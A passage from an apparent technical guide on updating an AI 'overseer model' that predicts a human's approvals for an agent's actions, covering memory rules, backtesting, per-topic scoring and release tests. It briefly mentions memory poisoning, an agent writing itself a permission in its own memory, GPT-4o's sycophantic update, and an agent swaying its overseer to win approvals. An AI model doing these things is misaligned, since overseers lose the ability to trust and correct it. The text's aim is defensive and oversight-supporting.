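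An overseer model needs less inference than HorizonBench requires, because the overseer's answers state the new judgment directly. If the only sign of a change is an event, such as a new job or a data breach, the system should ask the overseer. To set the 15%, Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants rated six related preferences on a seven-point scale before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of events were followed by a shift of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. Deleting every related entry after an event would therefore usually discard judgments that still hold.

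### When old entries are worse than none

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (August 2026) report in *TEPA* that a memory can do more harm than good. After a full reversal, an agent that kept every entry succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9%. Their method, TEPA, withdraws contradicted entries and achieved a success rate of 95.0%.

The figures are correct, but they measure how a program chose tools, not human judgments or language models. The program had to choose the right tool for each task, and the right tool changed without warning. Each of 50 runs had four phases of 40 tasks: stable, slightly changed, fully reversed and returned to the original. The memory kept supplying the tool that used to work, and the program kept choosing it. A version that processed real files gave nearly the same results.

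Zhou and colleagues state when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η the chance that it then follows it, and b the benefit from entries that are still correct. Keeping everything is worse than having no memory if

ξη > b.

A full reversal leaves almost nothing correct, so b is close to zero. After a partial change, most entries still help. Suppose an agent handles ten equally common kinds of task, always follows its memory, and would be right 30% of the time without one:

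| Kinds of task that changed | Keep every entry | Delete everything | Withdraw only the outdated entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 90% | 30% | 93% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Keeping everything is worse than deleting everything only when more than seven of the ten kinds have changed. In the 1,000-label log, only the person's view on drafts has changed, and drafts make up 28% of the labels.

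The study's results show that withdrawing entries hurts performance when old knowledge still holds. TEPA led the agent that kept everything by 0.740 during the reversal, but by an average of only 0.167 over all four phases. Since the phases were equally long, the agent that kept everything must have led by about 0.02, on average, in the other three.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated changing user preferences. After the preferences fully reversed, an agent that kept every entry scored 0.138, while an agent with no memory scored 0.837. But fresh feedback in the current session determined the right answer, so the agent without memory probably lost little. An overseer model seldom has such feedback when it decides about a deletion.

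TEPA gives each entry a key, such as the kind of task, and compares only entries with the same key, so it depends on keys that correctly group entries about the same matter. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, its success during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. If an overseer's judgments about drafts and deletions were stored under one key for "company documents", new approvals of drafts could cause TEPA to withdraw the refusals of deletions.

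### Four rules for a contradicted entry

Suppose the overseer has now approved 64 of the last 80 drafts and has also approved one deletion, of a duplicate record. Suppose too that the approved drafts all went to consultants and the refused ones to clients. The memory then depends on which rule the system follows:

| Rule | Entry on drafts | Entry on deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | The latest answer, whichever it was | Approves deleting records |
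| Keep both, with dates | Refused 180 of the first 200, approved 64 of the last 80 | Refused 20 of 20 about 50 weeks ago, approved 1 this week |
| Narrow the old entry | Refuses to share with clients, approves sharing with consultants | Refuses to delete records, except duplicates |
| Ask the overseer | Unsettled until the overseer says which recipients the approval covers | Refuses until the overseer says which records the approval covers |

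**Overwriting** adapts fastest and works well when each new entry is a plain fact. In one such test, overwriting and TEPA both scored 0.890, while keeping everything scored 0.583. Overwriting works badly for an overseer's answers. If 80% of drafts get approval in no particular order, the latest answer matches the next one only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while always predicting approval is right 80% of the time. If the overseer refuses 20 deletions and then approves one, overwriting keeps only the approval.

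Overwriting can also fail to remove a stale entry. In the tool-changing test, overwriting scored 0.210, the same as keeping everything, because it recorded only successes. The old entry kept the program from trying the new tool, so no new success replaced that entry. Outdated refusals can persist for the same reason.

**Keeping both** entries loses nothing, and for deletions the model can compare the 20 refusals with the one approval. For drafts, it has to work out that the newer entry replaces the older one, which it may not do. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system called LightMem on cases where a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. When the new remark arrived, LightMem found the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but it judged only 3.3% of those entries to need an update. The wording of a request also matters. On the simpler conflicts,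 the best language model recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked directly, but only 30% when the request was worded as if the old fact still held. The system should therefore mark the old entry on drafts as replaced, and ask "would the overseer approve this?" without suggesting an answer.

**Narrowing** gives the best result on drafts, because the two conditions explain all 80 recent answers. It also keeps the refusals on clients that overwriting would have lost. But the pattern it relies on may be accidental. One approved deletion doesn't show whether the overseer agreed because the record was a duplicate, because it was old, or by mistake. The narrowest reading is the safest, so the exception should cover only exact duplicates until the overseer confirms a broader one.

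**Asking** the overseer settles the scope directly. One question, such as "Does this apply to clients too?", may replace dozens of labels. But asking after every contradiction would be tiresome. The log has 20 early approvals and 16 late refusals on drafts, which would mean 36 extra questions on that topic alone. Asking is most worthwhile for deletions, where the overseer would have few questions to answer and a wrong guess does lasting damage. Entries that no label contradicts still need the schedule for asking again.

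A prototype by Chao and colleagues, CUPMEM, combines several of these rules. When new evidence arrives, it marks each related entry as current, outdated, replaced or unknown, and it bases answers only on current entries. It scored 68.0% on their test, compared with 8.7% for the same language model without CUPMEM. Its scores were much lower when a request gave no hint that anything had changed (32% and 43% on the two kinds of conflict). The "unknown" mark is useful for an overseer model because it lets the system stop relying on an old approval before there is evidence of what should replace it.

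For drafts, the system can narrow the entry once several labels support the distinction, and mark the old version as replaced rather than delete it. For deletions, it should keep the refusal, make an exception only for duplicates, and ask before deleting anything else. Each entry should also list the labels it is based on, so that the system can rebuild the entry if a summary distorts it.

The list of labels also helps expose entries that did not come from the overseer. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies memory poisoning, in which someone plants a false preference. It replayed the histories of 40 participants with six attacks planted in each, and a method that relied only on where entries came from still had a poisoning rate of 15%. An agent that can edit its own memory could also write itself a permission, so only the overseer's recorded answers should be able to create one.

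## Choosing the speed of updating and testing the new model before use

Every updating method has a setting that controls how quickly new answers displace old ones. For discounting it is γ, for replay it is the share of old labels in each batch, and for elastic weight consolidation it is the penalty strength λ. A designer can compare settings on the overseer's log. But the log mostly covers matters that come up often, so the designer needs to correct the comparison for this before relying on it.

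### Replaying the log in date order

In a backtest, the designer goes through the log from the oldest label to the newest. The model predicts each answer before learning from it, so no prediction benefits from an answer the overseer hadn't yet given. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) calls this prequential, or test-then-train, evaluation. The designer repeats the backtest for each setting and compares the scores.

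In the 1,000-label log, the overseer refused nine in ten of the first 200 drafts and approved eight in ten of the last 80. If the model predicts approval whenever its discounted approval rate is above one half, then after the change it gets about 20% of drafts right until that rate passes one half, and about 80% from then on.

| Discount per draft label | Drafts until the prediction switches | Expected correct out of the last 80 |
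|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 | 54 |
| 0.99 | 77 | 18 |
| None | More than 80 | 16 |

(The earlier lag calculation gave 85 drafts for γ = 0.99, because it assumed an endless run of older labels instead of 200.)

The best updating speed depends on how fast the person's views change. *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018) compared windows of 20, 50 and 500 examples on simulated streams. For its simplest classifier, the window of 20 gave the fewest errors under fast drift, and the window of 50 did best at an intermediate speed. Under fast drift, that classifier also had a lower error (25.3%) than two more flexible ones (33.7% and 36.1%). A topic with fast updating has few effective labels, so it probably needs a simple model too.

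If a designer picks the γ that scores best on the whole log, that score is too optimistic because the later answers influenced the choice. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) raises this objection to common research practice and describes an alternative, which is to choose settings on the first task and then keep them fixed. For an overseer's log, the designer could choose γ on the first eight months and test it on the last four. But a γ chosen while the overseer's judgments are stable may update the model too slowly when they are changing, so the designer needs to repeat the choice.

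Trying many combinations of settings on a small log also makes it more likely that the best-scoring one did well by chance. Some settings hardly affect the result. When Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy varied the smoothing factor of PEARL's error tracker from 0.1 to 0.7, the average rating stayed between 0.617 and 0.619.

*Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose the strength of protective penalties. The search first finds the best accuracy the model can reach on the new task without protection. It then sets the penalties to their maximum and lowers them in steps until accuracy on the new task improves or stops responding to the reductions. Applied to an overseer model, this lowers protection only as far as the new labels require.

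### Why a backtest favours fast forgetting

All 20 deletions came in the first weeks of the log. At every setting, the model predicted them from recent labels. Because there were no later deletions, the backtest can't show whether the model still predicted refusal after a year of purchases and drafts. The score for γ = 0.95 therefore reflects how quickly the model adapted to drafts, but not anything it may have forgotten about deletions.

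Leaving out the first weeks would remove the only deletions in this log, though designers may want to do so because a new model's early mistakes lower the score.

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found an extreme version of this bias. They used 460,000 dated photographs of 10,788 landmarks, in which neighbouring photographs often show the same landmark. A rule that ignored the pictures and repeated the last label was right about half the time. The researchers then compared two ways of training a network:

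| Training data | Accuracy on the next photographs | Accuracy across the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent photographs only | 82% | 5% |
| Random sample of all photographs so far | 34% | 42% |

The researchers trained only the last layer of the first network and all layers of the second, but further tests showed that the choice of data caused most of the difference. When they tested on photographs that came 256 places later, the accuracy of the networks trained on recent data fell by about 70 points, to well below that of the others.

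An overseer's log also has such runs, for example fifteen drafts for one client in one afternoon. The designer can make the model predict the whole afternoon before it learns from any of it. That removes the reward for repeating the last answer, but it doesn't add any deletions to the test. Hammoud and colleagues also found that methods with better retention tended to adapt better. This may not hold for an overseer's judgments, because old answers can become wrong in a way that the names of landmarks don't.

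The designer should therefore score each topic separately. The designer should also test the model at regular points in the backtest on a fixed set of cases from every topic, including topics with no recent cases. For this log, the designer should set some deletions aside before the backtest starts and test the model on them after each simulated month. The overseer should first confirm that they would still refuse those deletions.

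### Measuring what changed and what stayed

Two scores keep the errors apart. Both use the answers the overseer would give today:

update accuracy = correct predictions on changed matters / all test cases on changed matters

retention accuracy = correct predictions on unchanged matters / all test cases on unchanged matters.

Continual-learning research has a related measure called backward transfer, which *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) defines as the influence of learning a new task on performance on an earlier one. If R(i, k) is the accuracy on task k after training on task i, and there are K tasks, then

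backward transfer = the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over tasks 1 to K − 1.

A large negative backward transfer means catastrophic forgetting. The formula assumes that the right answers to old tasks stay the same. Suppose a model predicted refusal for every draft and was right 90% of the time, and after the update it predicts approval for every draft. Its accuracy against the old labels falls to 10%, so backward transfer is −80 points, even though its accuracy against the overseer's current answers rises from 20% to 80%. Backward transfer matches the change in retention accuracy only if the designer restricts it to matters where the overseer's view hasn't changed.

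Low update accuracy may mean that the update was too cautious, or that the new labels are few or noisy. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) describes a measure, intransigence, that can help distinguish these causes. It is the accuracy on a new task of a model trained on all tasks together, minus the updated model's accuracy on that task. For an overseer model, the comparison model would be a full refit that leaves out the stale labels. If the refit does no better on drafts, faster updating won't help.

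Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, built separate tests for facts that should stay, facts that should change and new facts. They continued training T5, a language model with 737 million parameters, on recent news. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Method | Facts that should stay | Facts that should change | Lost per point gained |
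|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 24.2 | 1.6 | – |
| Ordinary further training | 12.9 | 10.2 | 1.08 |
| Replay of old text | 13.9 | 6.5 | 1.74 |
| LoRA modules | 16.6 | 12.8 | 0.55 |
| Extra encoder, original one frozen | 20.3 | 12.7 | 0.28 |

The last column is their combined measure, which divides the points lost on facts that should stay by the points gained on changed and new facts. Replay did worst on this measure because it barely reduced forgetting and interfered with learning the changed facts. On retention alone, it did slightly better than ordinary training.

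Later tests also check whether a model still gives the outdated answer. In *Carpe Diem* (2023), most methods scored about as well on outdated answers as on updated ones, and models made to choose between the two picked the outdated answer more than half the time. When each judgment is either an approval or a refusal, this score adds no information, because a wrong answer on a reversed judgment is always the old one. It is more useful for written memories, where HorizonBench by Li and colleagues distinguishes relying on an old preference from failing to find any preference.

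*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives an example of tuning on only one of the scores. It compared eight methods of updating Qwen3-8B with monthly changes to Wikipedia. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's prompt and keeps the versions that score best on a validation set, which contained changed facts but no stable ones. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts (0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The stable-fact score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, with a method that keeps the model's predictions close to its own earlier ones. A designer therefore has to measure whether a method retains old judgments, even if it was designed for stability.

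### A scorecard that an average would hide

Suppose an update produces these results on 1,000 test cases:

| | Cases | Before | After | Change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common matters | 950 | 90% | 95% | +47.5 |
| Rare matters | 50 | 90% | 50% | −20 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 90% | 92.75% | +27.5 |

The overall figure rises by 2.75 points, although the model now does no better than chance on rare cases. If those cases are deletions and the new model errs by approving them, it is much more dangerous than the old one.

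A ratio of losses to gains can mislead as well. *Plug-and-Play Adaptation for Continuously-updated QA* (2022) counts how many old examples a model forgets for each new one it learns. If we treat the gains on common matters as updates, that ratio is 20/47.5, or 0.42, which looks good. The measure of Jang and colleagues compares percentage points instead and gives 40/5, or 8, which looks terrible. The two ratios differ because only counts reflect how often a topic comes up. Neither ratio includes the harm an error does.

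The accuracies also don't show which individual predictions changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. On the common matters, the net gain of about 48 could come from 48 improvements and no flips, or from 80 improvements and 32 flips. *MUSCLE* (2024), which studied updates to language models, found more negative flips when the overall gain was small. If the average improves only modestly, the tester therefore has reason to read the flipped cases. The tester should judge predictions by the overseer's current answers, because otherwise every successful correction of a stale judgment would count as a negative flip.

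### Building the test set

A random sample of recent cases would contain too few deletions and might also contain few changed views. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 records of users' interests over time and found that 77% were reinforced, 13% were fading and 8% were emerging. Interests are different from approvals, but if an overseer's views change as rarely, the tester has to look deliberately for cases where those views have changed.

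The retention test uses old cases that the overseer has confirmed. To check a case, the tester shows it to the overseer without the earlier answer. If the new answer matches the earlier one, the case goes into the retention set. If it differs, the tester asks about similar cases before moving the topic to the update set, because one contradiction may be noise.

If each answer has a 10% chance of departing from the person's settled view, and that view hasn't changed, the chance that two matching answers both depart from it is 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%. But keeping only cases with matching answers also removes many close calls, because people contradict themselves more often on those. Retention accuracy on the confirmed cases will therefore be higher than accuracy on ordinary requests.

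To test the model on matters where the person's judgment has changed, the tester holds back some recent labels from training, which might be 20 out of 80 recent drafts. They should hold back whole runs of related requests, because otherwise a test draft would be nearly a copy of a training draft for the same client on the same afternoon.

The hardest test cases closely resemble a judgment that changed, but their own answers should stay the same. If the overseer now lets the agent send drafts to consultants, the test should include drafts for clients, a consultant's request for the customer database, and a request to delete a draft. Researchers who edit single facts in language models use similar tests. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) describes one in which an edit changes an actress's mother tongue to English, and the tester then asks for Montesquieu's, which should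 still be French. A harder version puts the edited fact in front of the question. For an overseer model that reads a prompt, the tester could put the new approval for sending a draft to a consultant just before a request to delete a draft.

Refusal must be the correct answer in some of these cases, because otherwise a model that approves anything containing the word "draft" could pass. The tester should also vary the form of the question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that editing methods with very high success rates did much worse when the edited model was asked whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. An overseer model that predicts "approve" for a draft should also answer "no" when asked whether the overseer would object.

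*AdaHome* (2026), a study of a smart-home assistant, used separate sequences for stable routines, temporary deviations and permanent shifts. A tester can use the same approach to check an update procedure before any real change occurs. In one copy of the log, the tester adds one contradicting answer, followed by several that confirm the old view, and checks that the prediction returns to that view. In another copy, the tester keeps adding contradicting answers and counts how many labels the model needs to follow them. AdaHome took an average of 2.6 turns to follow such a change.

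### How many cases a topic needs

Suppose the old model is known to be right 90% of the time on a topic, and the tester wants to notice a fall to 80%. The error rate would rise from p₀ = 0.1 to p₁ = 0.2, a difference of δ = 0.1. The one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, is

N ≥ ((z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/δ)².

For a 5% chance of a false alarm, z_α is 1.645. For an 80% chance of noticing the fall, z_β is 0.842. The result is

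((1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)/0.1)² ≈ 69 cases.

A correction for small samples adds 1/δ, which brings the number of cases to 79. The tester needs that many for each topic they want to check, so ten topics would need nearly 800.

A topic with only 20 test cases forces a choice between missed falls and false alarms. These figures come from the exact binomial distribution:

| Raise the alarm at | False alarms at 90% accuracy | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% | Chance of noticing a fall to 50% |
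|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 4% | 37% | 99% |
| 4 errors | 13% | 59% | over 99% |
| 3 errors | 32% | 79% | over 99% |

A test on twenty cases would almost certainly reveal a collapse like the one in the scorecard, but could easily miss a fall to 80%. For deletions, the three-error alarm may be worth using despite its false alarms if each false alarm leads to only a few more questions.

For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends calculating the error margin on such a score with Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical methods instead of the usual normal approximation. If a model gets 20 of 20 right, the normal approximation gives a margin of zero. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every accuracy equally likely gives a 95% chance that the true accuracy is above about 87%. Raising that bound to 99% would take 298 correct answers with no errors, so a small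 test can't justify letting an agent delete records without asking.

Rewording each of the 20 deletions ten times produces 200 prompts but not 200 independent cases, because a model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong. The variants are still useful for finding errors. The tester can also train on 16 deletions, test on the other four, and repeat until all 20 have been used for testing, though this tests the training procedure rather than the final model. If the new model approves a deletion that the old one correctly refused, someone should read the case, regardless of the overall statistics.

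### Setting the speed by cost

Suppose the designer compares outcomes by the minutes of work each one takes up. A question takes the overseer 2 minutes, and a needless refusal wastes 8. A wrong purchase takes 10 minutes to return, and a wrong deletion takes 4,800 minutes, or ten working days, to repair as far as possible.

These costs determine what the system should do with a prediction. If the predicted chance of approval is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the harm, and refusing has an expected cost of 8p. Asking costs 2. The system should take the cheapest option:

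- For purchases, it should act above 80%, refuse below 25% and ask in between.
- For deletions, it should act only above 99.96%, refuse below 25% and ask in between.

The costs of the outcomes also determine how fast the model should learn. The yearly cost of a setting is the number of times each outcome occurs in a year multiplied by its cost, added up over all outcomes. In this made-up comparison, the agent considers 700 purchases and 10 deletions a year.

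| Setting | Wrong approvals | Needless refusals | Questions | Cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, fast | 14 | 20 | 90 | 480 |
| Purchases, slow | 40 | 50 | 30 | 860 |
| Deletions, fast | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2,404 |
| Deletions, slow | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 248 |
| Deletions, slow with re-asking | 0.02 | 0 | 8 | 112 |

For purchases, the fast setting requires three times as many questions, but the benefit of following changes sooner outweighs the extra questions. A backtest can supply these counts because new purchases keep arriving. For deletions, the slow setting is far better overall, and asking eight questions a year under the re-asking schedule improves the result further.

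Twenty test cases are too few to measure the deletion figures, so the designer has to guess them and check whether the conclusion depends on the guess. Here it hardly does, because eight questions take 16 minutes and save time overall if they prevent one wrong deletion in 300 years. The system could also ask before every deletion. With only ten requests a year, this would take 20 minutes in total, less than any row in the table. The slow setting would still help by keeping the agent from proposing deletions the overseer has always refused.

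### Deciding whether to release the update

The designer should set a pass mark for each topic before seeing the results. For purchases, this might be an update accuracy of at least 85% and a retention accuracy no more than three percentage points below the old model's. For deletions, the new model might have to refuse every deletion that the old model correctly refused. The marks must also allow for the overseer's inconsistency, which limits even a perfect model's score.

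OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that went wrong without such a mark. After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, became noticeably more likely to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the behaviour.

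OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched anyway. Three days after completing the rollout, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat sycophantic behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the user tests look good.

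This was a general model with a huge number of users, and the account comes from the company itself. But an overseer model can go wrong in the same way if a lot of recent feedback outweighs an older restraint that no test covers.

OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it still had a copy. For an overseer model, the system should save the weights, settings, written memory and date of the last label used. An old version won't reflect the person's recent refusals, so the system should enforce those separately until a corrected update is ready. Restoring a model also can't bring back deleted records, so for a trial period the system could take an irreversible action only if both the old and new models predict approval, and ask the person when the models disagree.

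A failure on one topic needn't block the whole update. If the new model fails on deletions, for example, the system can keep using the old model for deletions and use the new one for purchases. The designer can also try averaging the weights of the two models. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* and reduced negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) without losing the new model's gain in accuracy.

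In the earlier two-weight example, the old weights were (−1, 0), and training only on approvals of sharing changed them to (0, 1). Three quarters of the way from the old weights to the new ones, the weights are (−0.25, 0.75), which give sharing a score of 0.5 and deletion a score of −0.25. Both scores have the correct sign, but the one against deletion is weak. A mixture of old and new weights therefore needs the same tests as any other candidate.

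When a candidate fails, the pattern of its errors usually suggests where to look:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Low update accuracy, high retention accuracy | The update is too slow, or it protects stale judgments | Raise the speed for that topic, and remove contradicted labels from replay and from the penalty |
| High update accuracy, low retention accuracy | New labels are overwriting old judgments | Replay more cases from quiet topics, or restrict which parts of the network change |
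| Both low, and a full refit does no better | Noisy labels or a missing feature | Check the recorded context and reasons, and ask the overseer about the same cases again |
| Errors on cases next to a change | The model has applied the new view too widely | Add the recipient or condition as a feature, or narrow the memory entry |
| Correct on logged requests, wrong on reworded ones | The model has memorized a few examples | Collect varied cases and repeat each one less often |
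| Predictions swing back and forth between updates | The effective sample size is too small | Use a slower discount, or require more contradictions before a change |
| No contradictions on a topic for months | The agent has stopped proposing that kind of action | Ask the overseer about old cases on a schedule |
| Approvals increase after the agent argues for them | The agent may be influencing the overseer | Check what the overseer saw, and wait for independent confirmation |
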